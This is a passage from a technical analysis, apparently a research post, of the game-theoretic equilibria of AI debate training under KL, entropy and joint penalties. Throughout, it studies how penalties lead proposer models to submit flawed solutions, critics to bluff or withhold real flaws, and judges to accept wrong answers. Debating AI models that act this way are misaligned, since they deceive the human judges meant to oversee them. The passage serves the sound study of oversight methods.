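This tradeoff is bad for honesty, as the same division of the per-word penalty shows when λ = 0.003. In the game as trained, the critic would refute the flawed solution at length, so the proposer would always submit the correct one. Under the separable penalty, the critic incurs a penalty of 0.3 for being prepared to give the long refutation, whether or not the flawed solution appears, and gains 0.75 from the refutation each time it does. Being prepared is therefore worthwhile only if the flawed solution appears more than 40% of the time. In equilibrium, the proposer submits it exactly 40% of the time, and the critic refutes it at length in about 7% of those debates, just often enough to stop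 the proposer from submitting it more. For any λ below 0.0075, the proposer submits the flawed solution in a fraction λ/0.0075 of debates.

The division is also impractical for language models, because any one solution text has a tiny probability, which would make the multiplier enormous. Perolat and colleagues note that the version with the credit is easier to use with sampled play because it avoids the division.

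Experimental economists face a similar choice when they model people who make mistakes. In a centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. Experimenters can let them decide as the game unfolds or ask for complete plans in advance. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) explains that when noisy players decide during the game, they respond to what they stand to gain from the point they have reached. When they plan in advance, the payoffs from that point are smaller because they are scaled down by the chance of reaching it. Ordinary debate training resembles deciding during the game, because once the critic sees a solution, it has as much incentive to answer a rare one well as a common one. The separable penalty resembles planning in advance and weakens the critic's incentive to prepare for rare solutions.

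### One equilibrium or several

Opponent-dependence does not, by itself, create multiple equilibria. Suppose the debaters alternate, each sees the whole transcript, and each pays a KL penalty on every turn it writes. Then one can find the equilibrium by working backwards:

1. Fix a transcript that is complete except for the last turn. The last writer faces a known reward for every text it might write, minus a KL penalty. As in the two-turn game, this has exactly one best policy.
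2. Both debaters' expected rewards from that transcript onwards are now definite numbers, with the last writer's penalty included.
3. Move back one turn. The writer there faces a definite number for every text it might write, minus its own KL penalty, and again has exactly one best policy.
4. Repeat until the first turn.

No step uses the sum of the rewards. The game as trained and the credited version each have a unique equilibrium, but the two equilibria may differ.

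Working backwards finds the only policies that are optimal after every transcript. A Nash equilibrium doesn't have to meet this condition, because a policy can include threats that are never carried out. In the word-limit example with λ = 0.008, one equilibrium has a critic that would answer any flawed solution with 250 words, so the proposer always submits the correct one. If the proposer did submit a flawed solution, the critic would do better with 150 words, earning 0.15 instead of 0.10. Because the proposer never does, the threat doesn't lower the critic's reward.

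A KL penalty on the proposer removes this honest equilibrium. The proposer then submits the flawed solution at least occasionally, if the reference model could write it. The critic then has to carry out its threat, and does better by dropping it. Zeng and colleagues obtain a similar effect by assuming that play can begin in any state, so every part of both policies is tested.

The argument still holds when debaters reason privately, as long as each discards its reasoning at the end of its turn, because then only the visible text affects what follows. If a debater kept its reasoning for later turns, its opponent would have to guess what that reasoning was, and nobody could solve the game one transcript at a time.

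When debaters write simultaneously, each debater's remaining penalty at the last turn depends only on its own policy, so with KL penalties there is one equilibrium for each transcript up to that point. This argument doesn't extend to earlier turns, because the penalties still to come depend on what both debaters write.

Suppose two debaters write openings at the same time and can frame the question in either of two ways. If their frames match, both can write a closing speech within the word limit, and each wins half the time. If the frames differ, each needs 30 words over the limit to answer the other's argument, with a penalty of 0.01 per word. A debater that doesn't answer always loses to one that does, so both answer and take a penalty of 0.3. Each debater's expected payoff is therefore 0.5 if the frames match and 0.2 if they differ. With a KL penalty of τ = 0.1 on the openings and a reference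 model that uses each frame half the time, the game has three equilibria, in which both debaters use the first frame 50%, about 93%, or about 7% of the time.

Letting one debater open first removes the ambiguity. The second debater then matches the first's frame about 95% of the time, and the first uses each frame equally often. The zero-sum credit also removes the ambiguity. After a mismatch, each debater loses 0.3 and receives the 0.3 the other lost, so neither gains by matching, and the even split is the only equilibrium left. Cen et al. and Zeng et al. prove that the equilibrium is unique in Markov games with this kind of credit. Perolat et al.'s uniqueness result covers a broader class of games, including every two-player zero-sum game, but not the opening game without the credit.

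Some debates use simultaneous turns. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters write their speeches this way, and in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), both sides wrote their rebuttals at the same time.

### Penalties that are joint by design

Some proposed rewards deliberately make each debater's reward depend on what the other says. An obvious one penalises both debaters if the judge cannot reach a conclusion, to encourage them to argue clearly. Vojtěch Kovařík has argued that this would break debate because it would discourage debaters from pointing out flaws.

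In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Suppose the debate is otherwise even, so the debater's chance rises from 0.50 to 0.55 if the judge is not confused. If confusion leads to a draw, counted as half a win, the expected score from pointing out the flaw is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545, compared with 0.50 for staying silent. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, the expected score falls to 0.495, so the debater does better by staying silent.

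Each debater does what is best for itself, so this can happen without collusion. With these figures, a debater still speaks up if its chance of winning is below 45%, so the rule mostly silences debaters that are level or ahead, which often includes an honest debater with a strong case.

The proposal does address a real problem. When a draw is worth half a win, a debater with a 10% chance of winning can raise its expected reward to 0.5 by making the debate impossible to follow. If both debaters lose an inconclusive debate, it gets no reward from that tactic. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs, which did the same as or worse than training without a critic, but they don't say why.

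A developer could keep the debaters' total payoff constant by counting every inconclusive debate as a loss for one chosen side, but the other side would then gain from confusing the judge. If the critic takes the loss, for example, the proposer gains from giving an obscure solution. Kovařík objects to joint penalties when debate is used to find the flaws in an AI's answer, but allows that they might make human discussions more productive and could suit other uses of argument.

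Another proposal is to penalize a critic heavily if the proposer can show that its critique was spurious, which would give the critic a reason to concede when the solution is correct. Without this penalty, a critic whose reward is one minus the proposer's has nothing to lose by bluffing against a correct solution, because conceding earns it almost nothing. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, critics often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when they were instructed to confirm correct solutions.

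The fine is opponent-dependent, since the same critique costs nothing if the proposer fails to challenge it. It also relies on the judge to tell spurious critiques from valid ones. If an objection raises the critic's chance of winning by g, and the judge upholds a complaint against it with probability e, the critic raises it only if g exceeds e times the fine. Some invented figures show how this can go wrong:

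| Objection | Gain in win probability (g) | Chance that a complaint succeeds (e) | Fine that deters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff | 0.20 | 0.50 | above 0.40 |
| Obvious real flaw | 0.60 | 0.05 | above 12 |
| Subtle real flaw | 0.15 | 0.40 | above 0.375 |

A fine of 0.5 is useful because it stops the bluff while the critic still raises obvious flaws. But any fine large enough to stop the bluff also stops the critic from raising the subtle flaw, which is the kind a judge most needs a critic to point out. Transferring the fine to the proposer would make the debaters' rewards add up to a constant again, but it would also reward the proposer for calling valid critiques spurious, which would probably make such complaints succeed more often.

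Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose its own stance, and hope to train debaters with what they call a mixed-sum game. If the debaters disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, they both lose if they are wrong and get nothing otherwise. A critic facing a correct solution then has no reason to invent objections. Julian Michael, another debate researcher, objected to the non-adversarial format this game builds on. He thought it looked more like a grader with scaffolding than like debate, and wanted tests of the adversarial setting.

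The mixed-sum reward works better when the developer can reliably find out that both debaters are wrong. Suppose a win scores +1, every loss scores −1, and the critic has spotted a flaw. Disagreeing gives it an average reward of 2w − 1, where w is its chance of convincing the judge. Agreeing gives it −d, where d is the chance that someone catches the shared mistake anyway. The critic disagrees only if w exceeds (1 − d)/2. Elasky and colleagues used mathematics, logic and code problems whose answers a program can check, so d could be close to 1 and the critic would nearly always disagree. On questions without an answer key, d might be 0.1, and a critic with a 40% chance of convincing the judge would agree with a solution it knows to be wrong.

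## What equilibrium does an entropy or KL penalty produce?

With an entropy bonus or KL penalty, each debater favours the options that win more often but keeps some probability on everything its reference model might write. Economists had already studied the entropy version as the quantal response equilibrium (QRE). Each debater also adapts to the shift in its opponent's play, so a QRE differs from the unpenalised equilibrium with noise added. In a small game between a proposer and a critic, a moderate KL penalty on both players cuts the share of correct solutions from 70% to 54%.

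### The best response to a fixed opponent

Write u(a) for a debater's probability of winning with option a against a fixed opponent, and x(a) for the probability that it picks a. The debater's best response has the same form as the critic's best reply in the two-turn game:

x(a) ∝ ρ(a) exp(u(a)/τ),

where ∝ means that the right-hand sides still have to be rescaled to sum to one. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) uses the same rule with η in place of 1/τ. At this best response, u(a) − τ log [x(a)/ρ(a)] has the same value for every option that the reference model might write. If it were higher for one option than for another, the debater could gain by moving a little probability to the first.

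With only two options the rule is easier to read in log odds, where logit p = log [p/(1 − p)]:

logit x = logit ρ + [u(a) − u(b)]/τ.

At τ = 0.1, an advantage of 0.1 in win probability multiplies the reference model's odds by 2.7, and an advantage of 0.23 multiplies them by 10. The multiplier depends only on the ratio of the advantage to τ. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) make the same point about people in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, where doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling the precision of people's choices. Training code that pays +1 for a win and −1 for a loss doubles the gap between options, so it needs τ = 0.2 to produce the same behaviour as τ = 0.1 does here.

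A language model chooses among a huge number of texts, so modeling its choice as a game with two options needs some justification. Suppose all correct solutions win equally often. Summing the formula over them shows that their total probability follows the same rule, with ρ replaced by the reference model's total probability of writing a correct solution. The number of ways to phrase a solution therefore has no separate effect under a KL penalty, but it does under an entropy bonus, which treats every text as equally likely by default. If a correct solution had eight phrasings, a flawed one had two, and all ten won equally often, a model trained with the bonus would write the correct solution 80% of the time.

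When the reference is uniform, ρ(a) cancels and the formula becomes the logit response:

x(a) = exp(u(a)/τ) / Σ exp(u(b)/τ),

with the sum running over all options b. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built an equilibrium from responses of this smooth kind. Players favour options with higher expected payoffs and assume that everyone else does so too. A QRE is a set of policies in which each one is the smooth response to the others, just as a Nash equilibrium is a set of exact best responses. The logit version corresponds to an entropy bonus. With a KL penalty, the definition is the same except that each response starts from the reference model's probabilities.

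### A proposer and a critic

Suppose a proposer submits either a correct solution or a flawed one. The two look alike until someone checks, so the critic must decide whether to check carefully or attack generically before it knows which it has. The entries are the proposer's probability of winning:

| | Critic checks carefully | Critic attacks generically |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9 | 0.6 |
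| Flawed solution | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A careful check exposes a flawed solution but confirms a correct one, so the critic does better to bluster when the solution is correct. Let x be the probability that the proposer submits a correct solution and y the probability that the critic checks carefully. The proposer wins with probability 0.6 + 0.3y if the solution is correct and 0.8 − 0.7y if it is flawed, so submitting a correct solution instead of a flawed one changes its win probability by y − 0.2. Checking carefully instead of blustering changes the critic's win probability by 0.7 − x.

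Without penalties, the equilibrium is therefore x = 0.7 and y = 0.2, and the proposer wins 66% of debates. Even this equilibrium is only partly honest, because if the proposer submitted only correct solutions, careful checks would never be worthwhile, the critic would stop making them, and flawed solutions would start to win.

Now add a KL penalty with τ = 0.1 for both debaters. The proposer's reference model writes correct solutions half the time, while the critic's checks carefully only 5% of the time, because careful checking is unusual in ordinary text. The critic can't tell the solutions apart when it chooses, so its penalty doesn't depend on what the proposer submits. The game is therefore still strategically zero-sum, with a single equilibrium, and the two best responses are

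logit x = logit 0.5 + (y − 0.2)/0.1

logit y = logit 0.05 + (0.7 − x)/0.1.

These equations have no simple algebraic solution, but we can solve them by trial and error. If x = 0.5, then y = 0.28, and the proposer's best response is x = 0.69, so 0.5 is too low. If x = 0.6, then y = 0.13, and the best response is x = 0.32, so 0.6 is too high. The guess and the best response match at about x = 0.536 and y = 0.214.

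The equal-value condition can be used to check that each player's strategy is a best response. Subtracting τ log [x(a)/ρ(a)] from an action's win rate should give the same value for all of that player's actions. A correct solution wins 66.4% of the time and a flawed one 65.0%, and both have a value of 0.657 after the subtraction. The critic wins 47.2% of the time with careful checks and 30.7% with generic attacks, and both have a value of 0.326.

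Here is the equilibrium at several penalty strengths, next to the equilibrium under an entropy bonus of the same strength. For the entropy bonus, each debater's default is an even split between its two options.

| τ | Correct solutions (KL penalty) | Careful checks (KL penalty) | Correct solutions (entropy bonus) | Careful checks (entropy bonus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 70% | 20% |
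| 0.01 | 68% | 21% | 71% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 62% | 22% | 75% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 21% | 77% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 16% | 76% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 8% | 66% | 52% |
| 1 | 47% | 6% | 58% | 53% |
| No limit | 50% | 5% | 50% | 50% |

As the KL penalty grows, the proposer goes from 70% correct to below its default of 50%, because of the penalty on the critic. Once τ passes about 0.13, the critic checks less than 20% of the time and flawed solutions win more often than correct ones, so training makes the proposer less honest than its reference model. The proposer's own penalty pulls it towards 50%.

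The entropy bonus has the opposite effect. It pulls the critic towards checking half the time, which is often enough that flawed solutions do badly and the proposer becomes more honest than in the unpenalised game. So whether a penalty makes the proposer more or less honest depends on what the critic does by default. A developer who wanted the KL penalty to favour honesty could start from a critic that already checks carefully, for example by fine-tuning it on good critiques before debate training.

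The proposer's win rate barely reflects these changes. It is 66% both in the unpenalised equilibrium and at τ = 0.1, but the share of debates in which the judge accepts a flawed solution rises from 20% to 30%.

Overshooting also occurs with human players. Goeree and colleagues describe an experiment in which two firms set prices between 60 and 160. Undercutting the rival is always profitable, so the only Nash equilibrium is a price of 60. But when undercutting brought little advantage, the average price was about 130. If a rival sometimes charges too much by mistake, a firm gains by charging a bit more too, which encourages the rival to go higher still. In a quantal response equilibrium, these reactions can move play far from the Nash prediction, rather than just scatter it around that point.

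### What a very small penalty selects

As τ shrinks to zero, the penalised equilibrium of this game approaches the unpenalised one, or a particular one if there are several. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that the logit version selects a single Nash equilibrium in almost every game as the errors vanish. In a zero-sum debate with a KL penalty of the same strength on both debaters, the limit is the equilibrium with the smallest total divergence from the two reference models.

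In the earlier game with brief true answers, detailed true answers and false answers, any mixture of the two true styles was an equilibrium. Suppose each reference model gives brief true answers 60% of the time, detailed ones 30% and false ones 10%. As τ falls toward zero, false answers disappear, and so does the advantage of detail, which only helps against them. The penalty is then too weak to affect honesty, but it still makes the debaters keep the reference model's preference for brevity, so they give brief answers two-thirds of the time and detailed ones one-third.

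A penalised equilibrium also moves smoothly when the judge changes. This is partly why Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, prefer QRE to Nash equilibrium. They want to infer a game's payoffs from how people play it, and a Nash equilibrium can jump when a payoff changes slightly. Suppose each debater can only choose between two styles of true answer, and the judge comes to favour the brief style by 0.01. Without a penalty, both would switch to always answering briefly. At τ = 0.1, the odds of a brief answer rise by about 11%.

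Inferring a judge's preferences from the debaters' behaviour is harder, because many sets of payoffs lead to the same equilibrium. Ling and colleagues point out that a game with n options for one player and m for the other has n × m payoffs, while the observed policies give only about n + m equations. Someone who saw the proposer and critic settle at 54% and 21% couldn't recover the four win probabilities in the table, even if they knew τ and both reference models.

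### Mistakes or deliberate trade-offs?

One interpretation of the logit formula is that the player picks the option that looks best after a random error is added to each payoff. The error may be a misjudgement or, as economists more often assume, the effect of influences an observer can't see. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a long right tail), the choice probabilities take exactly the logit form, and τ measures the size of the errors. The player then often picks options that are almost as good as the best one, but rarely picks much worse ones.

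This interpretation fits laboratory data fairly well. Goeree and colleagues discuss a matching game in which one outcome pays the row player 10 and every other outcome pays 1 or 2. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player still picks each row half the time, to keep the column player indifferent, and the column player avoids the column containing the 10 payoff 90% of the time. In experiments, row players choose the row with the 10 payoff more than half the time, and column players avoid that column less than 90% of the time. A logit QRE predicts both departures, though not their exact size.

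The same formula can also describe a player who makes no errors of judgement but is penalised for precision. In *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, Mattsson and Weibull derive logit choice from a decision maker who must exert effort to carry out its intentions accurately, with a penalty for that effort subtracted from its payoff. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (2013) models a decision maker who trades expected utility against relative entropy, another name for KL divergence. In both models, randomising maximises the player's payoff after the penalty is subtracted.

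A trained debater is closer to this cost model, because the developer includes the penalty in the reward. The critic that checks carefully 21% of the time isn't necessarily making a mistake. Its win rate is 16 percentage points higher with careful checks than with generic attacks, but checking carefully more often would add more to the penalty than to the reward from wins.

That choice is impossible under the usual error model. If the errors on the two options are independent and identically distributed, neither option is more likely to be overrated, so the player must pick the better one more than half the time. A rate of 21% would require the critic to underrate careful checks by 0.300 on average and generic attacks by only 0.005, which are the values of −τ log ρ(a) for the two options.

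Economists are wary of such adjustments because, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok showed, quantal response equilibrium (QRE) can fit any behaviour if the errors may take any form. Goeree and colleagues reply that the usual assumption of independent and identically distributed errors prevents this. A KL penalty breaks that assumption, but the theory still rules out some behaviour because the reference model fixes the adjustments in advance and a developer can measure them.

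How τ is interpreted matters most for predicting what further training will do. τ is a number the developer sets in the training code, so more training brings the proposer closer to 54% correct solutions, not 70%, unless the developer also lowers τ. If τ instead measured error, it would shrink as the debater became more capable, and the debater would drift towards the unpenalised equilibrium without any change by the developer. Stopping training early adds real errors, which may not follow the logit pattern, so a measured policy can differ from both equilibria.

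The setting that controls randomness when a finished model writes text is also called temperature, but it is separate from τ. Suppose a developer trains this proposer and critic at τ = 0.1 and then makes each always pick its likelier option. The proposer will always submit a correct solution and the critic will never check carefully, so the pair will no longer be in equilibrium. Against a critic that never checks carefully, a flawed solution would win 80% of the time and a correct one only 60%, so a proposer that resumed training would soon learn to submit flawed ones.

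### Equilibria of longer debates

In a debate with several turns, a policy specifies what the debater would write after every possible transcript. Game theorists have extended QRE to such games in two ways. In a normal-form QRE, each debater chooses a complete plan before the debate begins, with one smooth response over all possible plans. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) introduced the agent QRE, which treats each turn as the decision of a separate agent. That agent responds smoothly to the payoffs it can expect from that point on, given how everyone will play later.

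When every turn is visible, working backwards from the last turn gives the agent QRE. Goeree and colleagues do this for a four-stage version of the centipede game described earlier. In every Nash equilibrium, the first player takes the larger share at once. In an experiment, people took it at the first stage only 7% of the time, and the rate rose to 38%, 64% and 75% at later stages. An agent QRE fitted to these games, with a choice rule based on payoff ratios instead of the logit, gives 16%, 27%, 37% and 69%. It reproduces the steady rise but is far too low at the third stage.

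An agent QRE can change when a decision is split into turns, even if the split makes no strategic difference. Suppose a critic with an entropy bonus can attack generically, check step P or check step Q, and all three win equally often. If it chooses among them at once, it checks a step two-thirds of the time. If it first decides whether to check and then picks a step, the agent QRE has it check only half the time. McKelvey and Palfrey report that, in experiments by Schotter and colleagues, this kind of rearrangement changed people's play as the theory predicts. A KL penalty removes this discrepancy because the reference model's probabilities for the two steps add up to its probability of checking.

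The two kinds of equilibrium differ in how much weight they give each turn's entropy. Ling and colleagues prove that in a two-player zero-sum game, the normal-form QRE results from weighting the entropy at each decision by the probability that the player's own earlier moves lead there. The weight doesn't depend on the opponent's moves. A critic that speaks only once has no earlier moves, so the entropy of its reply to every possible solution gets full weight, even for solutions the proposer almost never submits. Replacing entropy with KL divergence gives the separable penalty from the earlier discussion of repairs, which reduced the critic's payoff for keeping refutations ready.

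Language-model training weights the penalty differently because it penalizes a debater only on turns that occur in sampled transcripts. The penalty on each reply is therefore weighted by the probability that both debaters' moves lead to it, as in the entropy terms of Zeng and colleagues. The same probability weights the reply's expected reward, so it cancels, and the critic favors its better replies to rare solutions as strongly as it would in an agent QRE.

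The proposer and critic example shows how much this matters if flawed solutions now have a visible gap, so the critic can choose its reply after seeing which kind of solution it faces. The win probabilities and reference models are the same as before, and τ = 0.1. Carefully checking a flawed solution raises the critic's chance of winning by 0.7. In a normal-form QRE, the critic multiplies this gain by the share of solutions that are flawed before comparing it with the penalty. If 10% of solutions were flawed, it would carefully check only about 10% of the flawed ones. With the penalty averaged over sampled transcripts, it would check 98% of them.

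The proposer responds to the difference:

| How the critic's penalty enters | Correct solutions | Careful checks of flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight on every possible reply (normal-form QRE) | 65% | 37% |
| Averaged over sampled transcripts (agent QRE) | 99% | 98% |
| Averaged over sampled transcripts and credited to the proposer | 89% | 98% |

The last row shows the KL version of the game that Zeng and colleagues analyse. The critic replies as it does in ordinary training, but the credit leads the proposer to submit flawed solutions more often.

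In *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) note that the agent QRE of a multi-turn game generally differs from its normal-form QRE, so a convergence theorem for one doesn't automatically apply to the other. Their own proof concerns the normal-form QRE, and for the agent QRE they have only experiments on small games. They also cover versions of these equilibria with a KL penalty towards a non-uniform policy, as debate training requires.

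The match between debate training and agent QRE is exact when each debater speaks once. If the proposer also writes a rebuttal, the equilibrium depends on whether the code subtracts the rebuttal's penalty from the opening turn's reward. In an agent QRE, the opening turn's reward reflects the rebuttal's effect on the verdict but not its penalty. Suppose a correct solution wins 70% of debates but needs a rebuttal that diverges from the reference model by 2 nats, while a flawed solution wins 55% with a rebuttal that doesn't diverge. At τ = 0.1, the first rebuttal's penalty is 0.2. Subtracting it from the opening turn's reward reduces the correct solution's expected reward to 0.50, below the flawed solution's 0.55, so the proposer favours the flawed one. If each turn is penalised only for its own divergence, the proposer favours the correct solution.

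## How far can the penalised equilibrium lie from the honest one?

The penalised equilibrium has win probabilities fairly close to those of the honest one when the penalty strength τ is small and the reference model would sometimes argue honestly unprompted. The debaters' behaviour can differ much more. For example, they may almost never use an honest argument that wins 20 percentage points more often than the alternatives, but use it nearly always when the penalty is reduced to a fifth of its strength.

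### What a debater can still gain

Let x* and y* be the debaters' policies at a penalised equilibrium, and let x be any other policy for debater 1. Since x* is a best response to y*,

A(x*, y*) − τ KL(x*, ρ) ≥ A(x, y*) − τ KL(x, ρ).

Rearranging gives

A(x, y*) − A(x*, y*) ≤ τ KL(x, ρ) − τ KL(x*, ρ) ≤ τ KL(x, ρ).

The left-hand side is the win probability that debater 1 would gain by switching to x. The last step drops a term that is never positive. So debater 1 may be giving up some win probability, but no more than the penalty it would incur by playing x.

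To apply this to honesty, let E be a class of texts, such as all those that give the correct answer with a sound argument, and let ρ(E) be the total probability that the reference model writes one of them. The cheapest way to write only texts in E is to keep the reference model's relative preferences among them and discard everything else. Each remaining text then becomes 1/ρ(E) times as likely as before, so the divergence is exactly log(1/ρ(E)). Arguing only from E can therefore gain the debater at most

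τ log(1/ρ(E)).

If the reference model writes such a text once in 10,000 attempts, the logarithm is 9.21, so the bound is 0.09 at τ = 0.01 and 0.92 at τ = 0.1. The larger bound is useless, because almost no change of policy could raise a win probability by that much. Rarity affects the bound less than τ does. If the reference model writes an argument only once in a million attempts, the bound at τ = 0.01 is still just 0.14.

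For an entropy bonus over n possible texts, the same reasoning gives a bound of τ log n, which is reasonable for a small game but far too loose for language. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and texts of 500 tokens, log n is about 5,756, so the bound at τ = 0.01 is 58. The equilibrium itself is also poor. Suppose that only e⁷⁵⁰ of those texts are intelligible. Even if an intelligible text always beat gibberish, it would be only exp(1/τ) times as likely as a given gibberish text, and the debater would mostly write gibberish until τ fell below about 0.0002. A KL penalty avoids this because the reference model gives gibberish almost no probability.

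The same reasoning applies to length and format penalties. If the honest argument needs 100 words over the limit and each extra word is penalised by 0.003, the debater may be giving up as much as 0.3 in win probability to avoid the penalty.

### General-sum debates and several turns

The derivation requires only that debater 1 maximises its own win probability minus its own penalty. It doesn't depend on debater 2's reward, so it holds whether or not the game is zero-sum. It can fail in the turn-by-turn version that credits each debater with its opponent's penalty, because a proposer may then submit a solution that wins less often to collect the credit.

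In a debate with several turns, KL(x, ρ) is the sum of the divergences at debater 1's turns, averaged over the transcripts that x and y* produce together. If the reference model would make a suitable honest move 1% of the time at each of three turns, the sum is 3 × 4.6 = 13.8 nats, so at τ = 0.01 the debater could gain at most 0.14 by arguing honestly throughout. The bound still holds if the training code penalises each turn only for its own divergence, provided the debater responds optimally after every transcript, including those that honest play would reach but current play rarely does.

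Published bounds for Markov games look similar. Cen and colleagues show that entropy terms change the total reward from any pair of policies by at most

τ (log m + log n)/(1 − γ),

where m and n are the numbers of options that the players have in each round. The discount factor γ makes each round count γ times as much as the one before, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of rounds that matter. Zeng and colleagues separate the two directions: the terms can raise the total by at most τ log m/(1 − γ) and lower it by at most τ log n/(1 − γ). Since these limits cover every pair of policies, they also cover the value of the game.

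With 100 options per player, τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the value can move by at most 0.46 in either direction. This is modest in both papers, where each round gives a reward of up to 1 and the total can reach 10. A debate gives only one reward, of at most 1, for the verdict, while the penalties accumulate at every turn, so the same shift would be nearly half the maximum reward.

For a single-round game, Cen and colleagues set τ = ε/[4(log m + log n)] so that the two players' possible gains from switching add up to at most ε. If each player has 100 options (m = n = 100) and ε = 0.05, τ is about 0.0014. Half of ε allows for an algorithm that hasn't fully converged. At the exact penalised equilibrium, bounding each player's gain separately shows that a τ four times as large would be enough.

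Incomplete training can leave a debater's penalised reward α below the best it could achieve, and the most it can gain by switching to x then becomes α + τ KL(x, ρ). *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) bounds α for one learning algorithm, with a separate reference policy and penalty strength for each player. It shows that the players' average policies are within α of equilibrium, where α is the sum of their average regrets plus a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds.

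A small α doesn't guarantee that the debater behaves as it would at its optimum. Against a fixed opponent, the shortfall equals τ times the divergence between the debater's policy and its best response. At τ = 0.01, a shortfall of 0.001 corresponds to a divergence of 0.1 nats, which can change the probability of writing an honest argument by up to 22 percentage points.

### Similar win rates, different behaviour

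Combining the two debaters' bounds limits how far the win rate can move. Let x° and y° be the policies at an honest equilibrium of the unpenalised debate, with value v. Since x° secures at least v against any opponent and y° concedes at most v,

v − τ KL(x°, ρ₁) ≤ A(x*, y*) ≤ v + τ KL(y°, ρ₂).

In the earlier game where a critic chooses between careful checks and generic attacks, these limits are 0.652 and 0.674 at τ = 0.1, although the proposer's share of correct solutions falls from 70% to 54%.

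*Breaking 1/ε Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games* (Su, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2025) distinguishes two measures of closeness to equilibrium, the amount the players could gain by switching policy and the distance from their policies to the nearest equilibrium. In an ordinary finite zero-sum game, the possible gain is at least some positive constant times the distance, so a small enough gain implies that the policies are close to an equilibrium. But the constant depends on the game. If it is 0.2, a possible gain of 0.01 allows a distance of up to 0.05, whereas if it is 0.01, the same gain allows a distance of up to 1.

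For a debater choosing between an honest argument and everything else, the constant is essentially the honest argument's winning margin. Call the margin Δ and let p be the probability that the reference model writes the honest argument. A debater that writes something else a fraction z of the time gives up Δz in win probability. The bound on that loss then limits dishonest play to

z ≤ τ log(1/p)/Δ.

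### A rare honest argument

When the honest texts all win equally often and so do the others, the best-response formula gives the actual odds of honest play:

odds = [p/(1 − p)] exp(Δ/τ).

With p = 0.0001 and Δ = 0.2, the results are:

| Penalty strength (τ) | Honest play | Dishonest play | Limit on dishonest play from the linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07% | 99.93% | None |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 99.5% | None |
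| 0.02 | 69% | 31% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 99.998% | 0.002% | 46% |

Honest play rises from 10% to 90% as τ falls from about 0.029 to 0.018. It reaches 50% at τ = 0.2/9.21 ≈ 0.022, where the advantage Δ/τ offsets the argument's rarity. A developer who tried 0.1 and then 0.05 would see honest arguments in under 1% of debates both times, and might wrongly conclude that lowering the penalty doesn't help.

The linear bound does not capture this switch. At τ = 0.01 it allows dishonest play in almost half of debates, while the true figure is 1 in 50,000. It is loose because it must hold for every possible margin. If the margin Δ were 0.075 instead of 0.2, the debater would use the honest argument only 15% of the time at τ = 0.01 and would lose 0.064 in win probability, not far below the bound of 0.092. Someone who doesn't know the margin can't improve on the bound by much.

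*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same formula for a model that earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The margin is then 1, so the switch comes at a much larger τ. With p = 0.0001, the halfway point is τ ≈ 0.11. Debate can require a smaller τ, because an imperfect judge may prefer the honest argument only slightly.

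The same paper analyses a penalty with the divergence reversed, KL(ρ, π), which mainly penalises a model for no longer writing texts that the reference model writes. Rescaling its formula for a margin of 0.2 gives honest play of about 50% at τ = 0.1 and 95% at τ = 0.01. The margin no longer has to offset the rare argument's low probability under the reference model before the debater uses it. But dishonest play disappears slowly, roughly in proportion to τ, and at τ = 0.01 it is still about 5%, compared with 0.002% under KL(π, ρ).

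A sharp switch also requires a margin that doesn't shrink with τ. In the game with careful checks and generic attacks, the critic adjusts until correct and flawed solutions win almost equally often. The proposer therefore gains little by choosing one over the other, and its behaviour changes gradually. For small τ, its share of correct solutions falls from 70% by about 1.6 percentage points for each 0.01 increase in τ.

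### The refutation can be rare too

The honest argument's margin depends on how well the opponent punishes the alternatives, and the opponent has a penalty of its own. Suppose a correct solution wins with probability h, and any flawed solution wins with probability r once the critic raises the right objection. The critic sees the solution before replying, and its reference model would raise that objection with probability q. By the critic's own bound, a flawed solution wins at most r + τ log(1/q). The proposer's margin for submitting a correct solution is then at least h − r − τ log(1/q), and its odds of doing so are at least

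[p/(1 − p)] · q · exp[(h − r)/τ].

The two reference probabilities multiply. Suppose the proposer's reference model writes a correct solution once in 10,000 attempts, the critic's raises the objection once in 100, and h − r = 0.6. The formula then guarantees that correct solutions are the more common kind only when τ is below 0.043. If the critic's reference model always raised the objection, the limit would rise to 0.065. Fine-tuning either model before debate training to write these texts more often allows a larger τ. A tenfold increase in p has almost the same effect on the limit as a tenfold increase in q.

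### What remains as τ goes to zero

Because each debater's strategy is optimal against the other's, we can also explain why the penalised equilibrium approaches the unpenalised equilibrium closest to the reference models as the KL penalty goes to zero. Suppose the debaters write at the same time with the same τ, and now let (x°, y°) be any unpenalised equilibrium, honest or not.

1. Debater 1 prefers x* to x°, and x° wins at least v against y*. So A(x*, y*) ≥ v + τ KL(x*, ρ₁) − τ KL(x°, ρ₁).
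2. Debater 2 prefers y* to y°, and y° concedes at most v to x*. So A(x*, y*) ≤ v − τ KL(y*, ρ₂) + τ KL(y°, ρ₂).
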